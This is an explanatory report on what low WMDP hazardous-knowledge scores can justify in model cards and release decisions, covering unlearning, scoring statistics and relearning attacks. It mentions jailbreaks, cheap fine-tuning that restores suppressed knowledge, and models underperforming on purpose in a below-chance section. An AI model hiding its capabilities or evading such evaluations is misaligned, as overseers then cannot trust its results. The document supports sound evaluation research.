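# What a low hazardous-knowledge score can justify in model cards and release decisions

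## Hazardous-knowledge tests and the decisions they feed

Developers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems. They usually ask the model a long series of factual questions, and the share it answers correctly is its hazardous-knowledge score. Developers report these scores in model cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its intended uses, the tests they ran and the risks they found. Before publishing the card, they also use the scores to help decide whether to release the model and in what form.

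Developers most often test for hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says AI companies use parts of WMDP to evaluate biological risk, though it considers the Virology Capabilities Test more informative. The UK government's open library of model tests, Inspect Evals, also includes WMDP, and its *WMDP* page gives a one-line command for running each part.

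A developer might conclude from a low score that a model does not know how to make a weapon and so cannot help anyone make one. Whether that conclusion is sound depends a good deal on what the developer did to the model before the test and on what users can do to it afterwards.

### How WMDP came about

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the WMDP benchmark in March 2024 with a consortium of academics and technical consultants. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explained why they thought the field needed it. AI companies kept their tests of dangerous capabilities private, and each test covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a poor result on one left the other routes unexamined. Researchers trying to remove hazardous knowledge from models also had no public way to measure how well their methods worked.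 Writing the questions cost more than $200,000.

The specialists began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions an attacker might run into at those steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The scores in the last column come from the first version of the question set.

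| Part | Questions | Stages of an attack behind the questions | GPT-4's score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Choosing, designing, building, testing and releasing an agent | 81.6% |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, transport, deployment | 59.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Reconnaissance, finding and weaponising flaws, break-in, keeping control | 51.8% |

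Every question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly scores about 25%, which is the floor of the scale.

Older accounts give a different number of questions for the exam, such as the 4,157 in the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. In April 2024 the maintainers removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently and biology questions with too little potential for misuse, according to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Scores from before that date therefore come from a somewhat different exam.

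The exam's builders aimed for questions more specialised than a textbook but short of instructions for a weapon, because publishing the most dangerous facts could have helped attackers. Each question concerns a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of it. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover one of these without describing a complete weapon. Experts flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team dropped it. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The process removed 122 biology questions. The exam's name includes the word "proxy" because its questions test knowledge related to the dangerous material, which the exam itself leaves out.

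The resulting questions can look harmless. TIME's coverage of the release included one in which the model has to identify "a characteristic feature of Epstein-Barr virus (EBV) that is often exploited" in research on herpesviruses. Epstein-Barr is the common virus behind glandular fever, and nobody could do harm with the answer. The builders assume that a model able to answer hundreds of such questions probably also has related knowledge that is more dangerous, and that a model unable to answer them probably does not.

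### What developers can do about hazardous knowledge

The benchmark was also meant from the start to serve as a target for methods that remove knowledge from models. Several quite different interventions can lower a score, so they need separate names.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text. They, or anyone else with access, can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, more selective set of text. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can greatly change the model's behaviour.

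Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and users have often found ways to get around the refusal, called jailbreaks. In one jailbreak described by TIME, people asked ChatGPT to play a late grandmother who had worked at a napalm factory. Input and output filters are separate programs that screen what a user sends and what the model returns, and block whatever looks dangerous without changing the model.

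Two other measures target the knowledge itself. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject from the training text before training begins. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety said that refusal training merely suppresses hazardous knowledge, whereas unlearning removes it. That is a fair account of the aim, but testers have to find out whether a given method achieves it.

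How useful each measure is depends on how the developer releases the model. Under closed access, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service, which it can filter, monitor or withdraw. Under open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. Nobody can recall them afterwards, filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model.

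### Why low scores are easy to produce

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method alongside the exam, at first under the name CUT and a month later in a simpler form called RMU. CUT is fine-tuning with two aims. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) away from their usual values. The direction of the push comes from comparing the activations for two short prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice at, say, penetration testing and the other that it is an expert. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, the method penalises any change. The quantity that training minimises is a sum,

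total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss,

where α sets how strongly the method protects general knowledge.

Unlearning worked well on the test it was designed for. Yi-34B-Chat, a mid-sized open model, fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions and from 45.8% to 29.2% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, fell much less, from 72.9% to 69.0%. But on MMLU's virology questions, which are closely related to the material targeted for removal, it fell from 56.6% to 27.7%, roughly what guessing would produce. Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability, and the chemistry score hardly changed.

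Anyone can repeat this, because the questions, the texts for unlearning, the code and some models with the knowledge already trained away are public. The biology texts include the papers that specialists used to write the biology questions. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of training because they wanted a method that removes a whole field rather than a list of answers. But a developer who follows the published method still trains the model to unlearn the papers behind the biology questions, so a low score on those questions is expected. That score is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge that the papers don't cover.

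Li and colleagues tested models on the 122 sensitive biology questions they had withheld from publication. Accuracy was close to that on the public questions both before and after unlearning, so the effect of unlearning was not confined to the published questions. But the withheld questions came from the same writing process and cover only biology, so the check is less independent than it may look.

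### Five claims a low score may have to carry

GPT-4 already answered about 82% of WMDP's biology questions correctly in 2024, so a low biology score from a capable model today needs an explanation. A small, weak model may score around 25%, which is chance level, because it knows little about anything. But if a model does well on university biology and scores no better than chance on WMDP, something has kept the knowledge out of its answers, and readers can't tell what from the score alone.

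People also ask very different things of the same number. At least five claims can stand behind the sentence "the model scored low on WMDP":

1. The model did not answer correctly. This is all that the score records, and it takes very little to bring about. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes a safety layer, SciGuard, that sits around a model, and treats lower accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions as a sign of stronger protection. The comparison case was a mere prompt, which instructed the model to pick an option at random whenever a question might involve something hazardous. Neither measure touches the weights. *ICCU* (2026) likewise uses WMDP as a benchmark for unlearning while relying on refusal rules placed in the prompt.

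2. The model does not know. A model may hold suppressed knowledge, which it does not show in ordinary testing but still has in its weights. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, raised this doubt when WMDP came out, telling TIME that it is easy to test whether a model responds to questions and harder to establish that the information is gone. Li and colleagues had tried to rule the possibility out by training a simple classifier to read the right answers off the unlearned model's activations. It did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the method does more than mask the knowledge.

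3. The model cannot be made to know cheaply. What matters here is the recovery cost: the compute, data and skill needed to bring the model up to the score it would have had without the safeguard. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text and its score on the cybersecurity questions came back, a result that sits uneasily with their reading of the classifier test. Data filtering can fail in the same way. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports on Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning on related viruses restored the targeted capability in 50 steps, in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Evo2 is not a chatbot and learns from DNA rather than prose, so the figure does not carry over to language models, but it does show that "never saw the data" and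 "expensive to teach" are separate claims.

4. The model cannot help an attacker. Here the relevant quantity is uplift, or how much further a person gets towards causing harm with the model than with what they could use anyway. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to put its facts together into a plan. TIME gave an example of the second half: GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, yet research at the time suggested that it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet. The first half is harder to check with an exam of this kind. Li and colleagues themselves caution that multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that only appear when a model works through a larger task from end to end.

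5. The model is safe to release. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, came close to this claim when he told TIME that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe. The paper he was promoting is more guarded, and warns that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

The claims get more ambitious down the list, but they don't always depend on the ones before them. A model that answers every question correctly might still be safe to offer as a closed service if the filters and monitoring are good enough. An attacker might also get help from a model that lacks some piece of knowledge by supplying it in the prompt. Anyone who wants to rely on a low score therefore has to decide which claim the decision depends on, then look for evidence of that claim.

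Which claims matter depends on how the model is released. For a closed service, it may be enough that users cannot get hazardous answers out of the model, whatever the weights contain, provided that the developer controls any fine-tuning it offers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, suggests that a provider could let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning again before serving it, to remove any hazardous knowledge that had returned. A provider cannot do this once others have the weights, and the newsletter acknowledges that CUT does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. A developer about to publish weights therefore has to show that the knowledge is hard to restore, or that restoring it would add little to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

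Li and colleagues also proposed a more modest use for WMDP, in which a score above some threshold could flag a model for closer examination, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help from it. In that role, WMDP is an inexpensive first screen, and a high score leads to more work. A developer who cites a low score as a reason to release a model is instead using the screen to justify doing less, and a mistaken low score then does far more harm. Such an argument belongs in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, where other evidence has to support the score.

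## Reading the number itself

Suppose a model card reports that a new model scored 30% on WMDP's biology questions. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model may well know only a little of the biology tested. That conclusion depends on how many questions the tester asked, whether a test-taker could answer them correctly without knowing any biology, and how the tester marked refusals. A reader cannot tell any of this from the percentage alone.

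### Margins and the correction for guessing

Luck moves any score on a finite list of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool and estimates how far the score would shift with a different draw. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/n),

where a is the accuracy and n the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a model that guesses among four options, the margin is 2.4 percentage points on the 1,273 biology questions, 1.9 on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 4.2 on the 408 chemistry questions and 8.5 on a sample of 100. A score of 30% on the whole biology part is therefore hard to put down to luck. On 100 questions, a model that knew nothing would do at least that well about 15% of the time.

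The usual formula becomes unreliable on small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. For 25 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 17.5% to 34.3%, close to what the usual formula gives. The difference matters more for scores near 0% or 100%, where the usual formula's margin of error shrinks towards zero.

Comparisons between models need a margin too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives one for every score. On chemistry, the coding model CWM got 64.6% and Qwen3-Coder 65.9%, each with a margin of about 4.5 points. That gap of 1.3 points is far too small to show that CWM has less chemistry knowledge, though the report describes it as the lowest scorer. On biology, the gap is 5.1 points and the margin on the difference is about 3, so the ranking holds. Miller recommends comparing two models question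 by question, which usually narrows the margin because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Guessing also inflates low scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4, and so

known share = (4a − 1)/3.

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 30% corresponds to knowing 6.7% of the answers, 46% to 28%, and 90% to 86.7%. The correction also widens the margin of error by a third, from 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points for a model that guesses on every biology question. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all four options. A model that could always rule out two options but never decide between the other two would score 50%, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers.

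A model that has lost its hazardous knowledge can still score above the 25% expected from guessing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) includes a hand check of 128 cybersecurity questions, in which raters judged 20 harmless. A model that kept its original 58% accuracy on those and guessed on the rest would score about 30%. A score can also stay above chance after unlearning because the text used for unlearning didn't cover some of the questions. A keyword search in *SHRED* (2026) found some trace of the correct answer in that text for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were accidental.

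### Answers that give themselves away

A bigger problem with the formula is that wrong options are not always equally tempting. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The correction for guessing would still give this rule a score of 28%, even though following it requires no knowledge of biology.

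O'Brien and colleagues then showed three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably hadn't memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out. Newer models can do this too. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone.

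The cybersecurity part also has questions that give away their answers. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) quotes one asking what the "-max_len" setting does in LibFuzzer, a tool for finding software bugs. Most people would correctly guess from the name that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

One remedy is to remove the guessable questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 biology questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868 in what they call the robust version. If the three models had guessed at random, they would all have been right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions, so nearly all of the 405 must have contained clues in their options. The rule is lenient, because a question stays in if even one model missed it. Still, their figures imply that the three models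 would answer only 27% to 34% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone.

Their other remedy removes the options from the prompt. The tester runs the model once for each of the four candidate answers and records the probability the model assigns to that answer as a continuation of the question. Each extra word lowers an answer's total probability, so the tester corrects for length. The candidate with the highest corrected probability counts as the model's answer. This doesn't work for questions that refer to their own options, such as those with "Both A and C" as a choice. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 such questions, leaving 1,076 in the option-free version.

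The last three rows of the table are models that O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves, one on ordinary text and two on text they had filtered to remove much of the relevant biology.

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 guessable questions | Robust version (868) | Option-free version (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
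| No filtering | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Llama's score drops by 26 points from the first column to the last, although its knowledge doesn't change. A developer could make a model look much safer just by changing the format, so scores in different columns are hardly comparable.

The guessable questions do seem to test some biology, though. The strong filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on them and by only 8.5 on the robust version. If the score depended only on test-taking tricks, removing biology text should have lowered it much less. A model with virology knowledge can often infer the missing question from the options and then answer it. The robust version is therefore a stricter test, but it excludes some real evidence of knowledge along with the noise.

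### Why the two formats can disagree

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. It did slightly better than data filtering when the model could see the answer options, but slightly worse on the version without options. A developer comparing the two safeguards could therefore conclude that either one is better, depending on which format they pick.

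The likely reason is that the formats test different abilities. When the prompt includes four options, a model can compare them and rule some out using general biology or familiarity with how exams work. The filtered models still had both, and they scored around 34% on the robust version. Without the options, a model has to assign a high probability to the correct wording from the question alone, and the filtered models dropped to about 25%, which is chance. Circuit breaking responds to whatever text is in the prompt, and four options full of virology terms probably trigger it more strongly than a question alone. This explanation for circuit breaking is conjecture, but it fits the results.

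Small reversals between formats may be noise. The weak filter beats the strong one by 0.8 points on the robust version and loses by 2.4 on the option-free version, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. It makes sense to report both formats and to be suspicious of a safeguard that looks good in only one.

### Scores below chance

A score can also be too low. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) follows the common convention that lower accuracy on WMDP means stronger unlearning. On the biology part, that convention stops making sense below about 22.6%, the bottom of the range expected from guessing, because a model that had lost the knowledge would score around 25%.

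Psychologists use this logic to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who does far worse than chance on a forced-choice test must be recognising the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this test to three small language models, using ten-option questions on which guessing gives 10%. When told to pick the least likely answer, two of the models scored well below chance, as low as 2.4%, so they could tell which answers to avoid. When told to underperform, none of the three scored below chance in any subject. Llama 3 8B mostly chose options E and F, regardless of which option was correct. So a model can underperform on purpose without scoring below chance, and a tester might spot it sooner by looking at how often the model picks each letter.

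A score below chance is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is hiding answers. A model that always avoided the longest option and chose at random among the other three would score about 18% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology.

The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal more than its score. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, applied unlearning, and compared the results with models that were never taught those facts. Every unlearned model gave the correct city a far lower probability than the untaught models did, even where their accuracy was similarly low. A model never trained on facts about a person has no basis for giving their true birthplace such a low probability. However, few developers have an untaught copy of their model for comparison, and part of the drop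 came from general damage to the models.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Whether a refusal affects the score depends on how the tester reads the answer. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. This method records an answer to every question, so a refusal can't show up. Other testers let the model write a reply and then look for a letter in it. If they mark refusals as errors, a model that would get 80% right if it answered every question, but refuses 70% of them, scores 24%, which looks like ignorance. Replies that the marking program can't read, such as gibberish from a damaged model, have the same effect.

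Refusals also depend on the prompt. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put WMDP's questions to two small models with and without the options. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time when it had to answer in its own words and almost never when it had to pick a letter. Most of the difference came from the instruction to reply with only a letter, which cut the probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05 on questions the model usually refused. The model was also right about as often on the questions it would otherwise refuse as on the rest. So a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether the model would answer users' questions, and refusal training is unlikely to explain a low score if the model was forced to pick a letter.

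Results also change when a model can decline to answer. *Leak@$k$* (2025) gave the biology questions a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose this option 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after unlearning with RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, and 94.2% after unlearning with NPO. On the standard four-option test, the models would have had to pick one of the four answers in all of these cases.

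### What a fixed public test leaves out

The margin of error covers only chance variation in which questions were drawn, so it would be just as narrow if the developer had trained the model on the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns of a related problem, which is that common ways of reporting benchmarks mix up accuracy on the particular questions in a test with accuracy on the wider set of questions they are supposed to represent.

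A safeguard can exploit that gap without anyone intending it. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) describes one that used a classifier to recognise hazardous questions. The classifier relied on a sentence that the testing software puts before every question, announcing multiple-choice questions on a named subject. Without that sentence, which an attacker would not use to begin a request, its accuracy was 37%, worse than a coin toss. Rewording or translating the questions, asking for written answers, or using questions the developer has never seen would expose such a failure.

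### What to look for beside the score

A low score is also easy to get by breaking the model. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method, to the model Zephyr-7B, its biology score fell from 63.7% to 43.8%, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also fell from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU lowered the biology score further, to 31.2%, while the conversation score fell only to 7.10.

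The most useful comparison is with harmless biology, because it shows whether the model has lost only hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues use the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU and leave out virology, which overlaps too much with WMDP. The choice matters because RMU hurt virology scores but barely affected college biology scores.

NIST put out draft guidance on automated testing for comment until the end of March 2026, and described consistent practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as only beginning to emerge. In the meantime, a reader can ask for six things before drawing anything from a score:

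- The subset: biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the tester used the full part, the robust version or the option-free one.
- The format, including the exact instructions and whether the tester compared letter probabilities or read a written reply.
- The number of questions that went into the score, after any exclusions.
- The 95% margin, and for a comparison between models, the margin on the difference.
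- How many answers were refusals or unreadable, how the tester marked them, and the accuracy on the questions the model did answer.
- The score on harmless biology in the same format, with and without the safeguard.

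## Finding out why the score is low

A capable model that scores 27% on WMDP's biology questions may lack the knowledge, or the knowledge may be present but suppressed. A tester needs a few more runs to tell which.

### The possible causes

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the model is too weak to know much biology, but that has become less likely. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured several models before applying any safeguard. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 62.3% on the biology questions, and Qwen3-32B scored 81.5%. A recent general-purpose model would have to be very small or trained on unusual text to score near chance without a safeguard.

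The developer may also have left refusals or filters on during the test. A tester who sends the questions through the public service measures the model and its filters together, which is reasonable if the claim is about the service but reveals little about the weights. To assess the weights, the tester has to switch the filters off and, where possible, use a copy of the model that never had refusal training.

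Poor elicitation is a third possibility. The prompt may be in a format the model handles badly, or a length limit may cut off its reasoning before it reaches an answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) put five solved biology questions before each test question. This raised the score of an ordinary Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 73.8% and that of an ordinary Zephyr-7B from 62.5% to 65.8%. Gains of that size matter when a score is close to a threshold, but they are far too small to explain a fall from 70% to chance. A mistake in the set-up could cause a fall that large.

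The last two causes are data filtering and unlearning. A filtered model may still have picked up some hazardous content elsewhere, and an unlearned model was trained on such content. Both can do badly on WMDP and well on everything else.

The table gives the result to expect from four checks if each cause were the only one at work. Real models can combine several.

| Cause | Version without safeguards | Example answers in the prompt | Harmless questions from the same field | Short fine-tune on related material |
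|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Equally low | Little change | Also low | Small gain |
| Refusals or filters left on | Much higher | Some refusals may stop; filters still block | Mostly normal | Refusals fade; separate filters still block |
| Poor elicitation | Equally low if tested the same way | Higher | Also low in the same format | Quick gain, even from harmless questions |
| Data filtering | An unfiltered twin scores higher | Little change | Mostly normal | Slower gain, mainly on what the new text teaches |
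| Unlearning | The original scores higher | Some gain after certain methods, none after RMU | Mostly normal, with losses on the closest subjects | Quick gain, including on facts absent from the new text |

A model might also underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning it on correct answers would then probably raise the score quickly, as it does after unlearning.

The first check is the easiest to interpret but not always available. A developer that used unlearning still has the original model, but one that filtered its data has an unfiltered version only if it paid for a second training run. The choice of harmless questions matters in cybersecurity as it does in biology. RMU cut Yi-34B's score on computer security from 84% to 46%, but its score on college computer science only from 63% to 57%.

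Only the last column clearly separates filtering from unlearning. The reason lies in how unlearning works.

### How RMU disturbs a model

RMU, the method Li and colleagues published with WMDP, is a good example because it lowers the score effectively. A language model processes each token (a word or part of a word) in a series of layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces unusable activations at one early layer (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B).

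Before training begins, the method draws a random direction u and keeps it fixed. A constant c sets how far to push. For hazardous text, the method computes

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) stands for the activations at the chosen layer for token t. Reducing this loss moves the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. For ordinary text from Wikipedia, it computes

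retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where h₀(t) stands for the activations of the original model. Reducing this one keeps ordinary text passing through as before. As with CUT, the earlier version, training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. It adjusts weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

Li and colleagues later found that CUT's effect came from making the activations larger. The direction of the push, which CUT took from the novice and expert prompts, did not matter. In Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grew very large after about 200 training steps. The later layers apparently cannot process inputs that large, so the model fails the question.

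RMU scrambles the input to the model's later layers, so they fail even though they keep their weights and whatever facts those weights encode. It doesn't locate stored facts and erase them. If further training undoes the scrambling, the facts can become usable again without anyone teaching them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because RMU changes so few layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

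Other methods work on the model's output. Ordinary training makes a text more probable, and gradient ascent reverses the process to make hazardous text less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more restrained form that limits the strength of the training updates. These methods also reward the model for no longer producing the answer, which can happen while the model still retains the fact.

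### Testing whether the facts are still there

The classifier that Li and colleagues trained detected very little remaining knowledge after unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024) pointed out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that such a classifier can miss knowledge that is in the weights but doesn't show in the activations. Classifiers of this kind do poorly on RMU models, yet people have jailbroken those models.

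Deeb and Roger also gave removal an exact meaning. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Unlearning has removed that answer only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the correct answer been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still reveal something about the answer, unlearning has at most hidden it.

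Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They apply unlearning to a set of facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the rest (157 questions). The fine-tuning cannot teach the model the test answers, so if the model gets them right, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

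They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the hazardous text combined with normal training on other text), and training on wrong answers. The facts came from lists of historical events, from MMLU and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They kept unlearning mild enough that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure is

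recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

Giving the original model the same fine-tuning cancels out any benefit from practising the question format. On facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Since guessing scores 25%, even a model that had lost all of this knowledge would have a recovery rate above zero. If the original scored 70%, that rate would be about 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that roughly four fifths of the original's accuracy above chance had come back.

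The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on the birth years of invented people, then applied unlearning. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same attack, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A developer who demonstrates an unlearning method only on freshly taught facts is therefore likely to overrate it.

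A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some of them might not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried the attack on a fairly hard case, a model they had trained to hide some invented birth dates while still giving others. The attack raised its accuracy on the hidden dates from 35% to 83%. The test also needs independent facts, which makes it unsuitable for skills such as programming.

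### Evidence since 2024

Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that the facts remain. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on a few samples from one part of WMDP can restore its performance on the other. In one attack, five samples of cybersecurity text were enough. Text about hacking cannot teach virology, so this is good evidence that the biology knowledge was still in the weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated material did not restore the knowledge, so a tester who uses generic text for the short fine-tune could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to recover.

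Whether relearning succeeds also depends on the training settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) attacked several well-known unlearning methods with biology material that excluded the test questions. None of them prevented relearning once the attack had tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step). The attack used far more than five samples, so it may have taught the models some of the biology from scratch. The result still shows that a single failed attempt at relearning proves little.

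Some newer methods leave less knowledge recoverable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's attack to pairs of models that had almost the same score after unlearning. In each pair, the model with an added protection recovered less, so models with the same low score can differ in how much knowledge is recoverable. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), fine-tuning on 60 samples brought a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO to 63% on the biology questions, about the same as the original Zephyr-7B. A hardened version reached only 36%. However, 60 samples is a small attack, and the hardened model would need to withstand attacks across a wide range of learning rates before anyone relied on it.

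### TRIAGE

The broadest comparison is TRIAGE, which Ataee and Triantafillou published in September 2026. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. They then attacked the models produced by 11 of the methods, in each case with the same five passes of training over 50 documents from the hazardous text. At four documents per update, that is a little over 60 updates. The unlearning runs took 10 to 15 minutes each for up to 500 updates, so the attack takes very little compute.

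The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general knowledge (MMLU without the subjects closest to WMDP). The table shows the eight methods that changed its biology score noticeably. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. DPO trains the model to prefer one answer over another, and Adaptive-RMU adjusts the strength of RMU's push during training. LoKU+FILA trains a small add-on to the weights.

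| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after the attack | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

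Among the five models that still worked, those with the lowest scores before the attack regained the most. Adaptive-RMU regained almost 42 percentage points, RMU 36.5 and DPO fewer than 6. That ordering is partly arithmetic, since all five ended with about the same score. The final scores matter more, and all five were within about a point of the untouched model's, well inside the 2.5-point margin of error. Someone choosing between these methods by their score after unlearning would have confidently picked Adaptive-RMU, but after about 60 updates it scored no better than the others within the margin of error.

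It seems unlikely that the 50 documents taught the models the answers, because so few documents would have had to cover most of 1,273 questions and then leave every model at its old score. Three other methods, ATU, Obliviate and RSV, had barely changed Llama-3.1-8B, and the same attack raised those models' scores by less than one point. But those models could already answer most of the questions, so this result doesn't show how much the attack would raise the score of a model that lacked the knowledge. Deeb and Roger's design uses independent facts, so it better addresses the objection that the documents taught the answers.

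The attack recovered almost nothing from the models in the bottom three rows of the table (gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA), but these models had also dropped to chance on general knowledge. The gradient ascent and gradient difference models each answered exactly 314 of 1,273 questions correctly, which suggests that both were giving the same letter every time. A report that gave only the two biology columns would make these broken models look the most secure. Even this damage doesn't guarantee that the hazardous knowledge is gone. Zephyr-7B did just as poorly on general knowledge after gradient ascent, and the attack still restored 16.5 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

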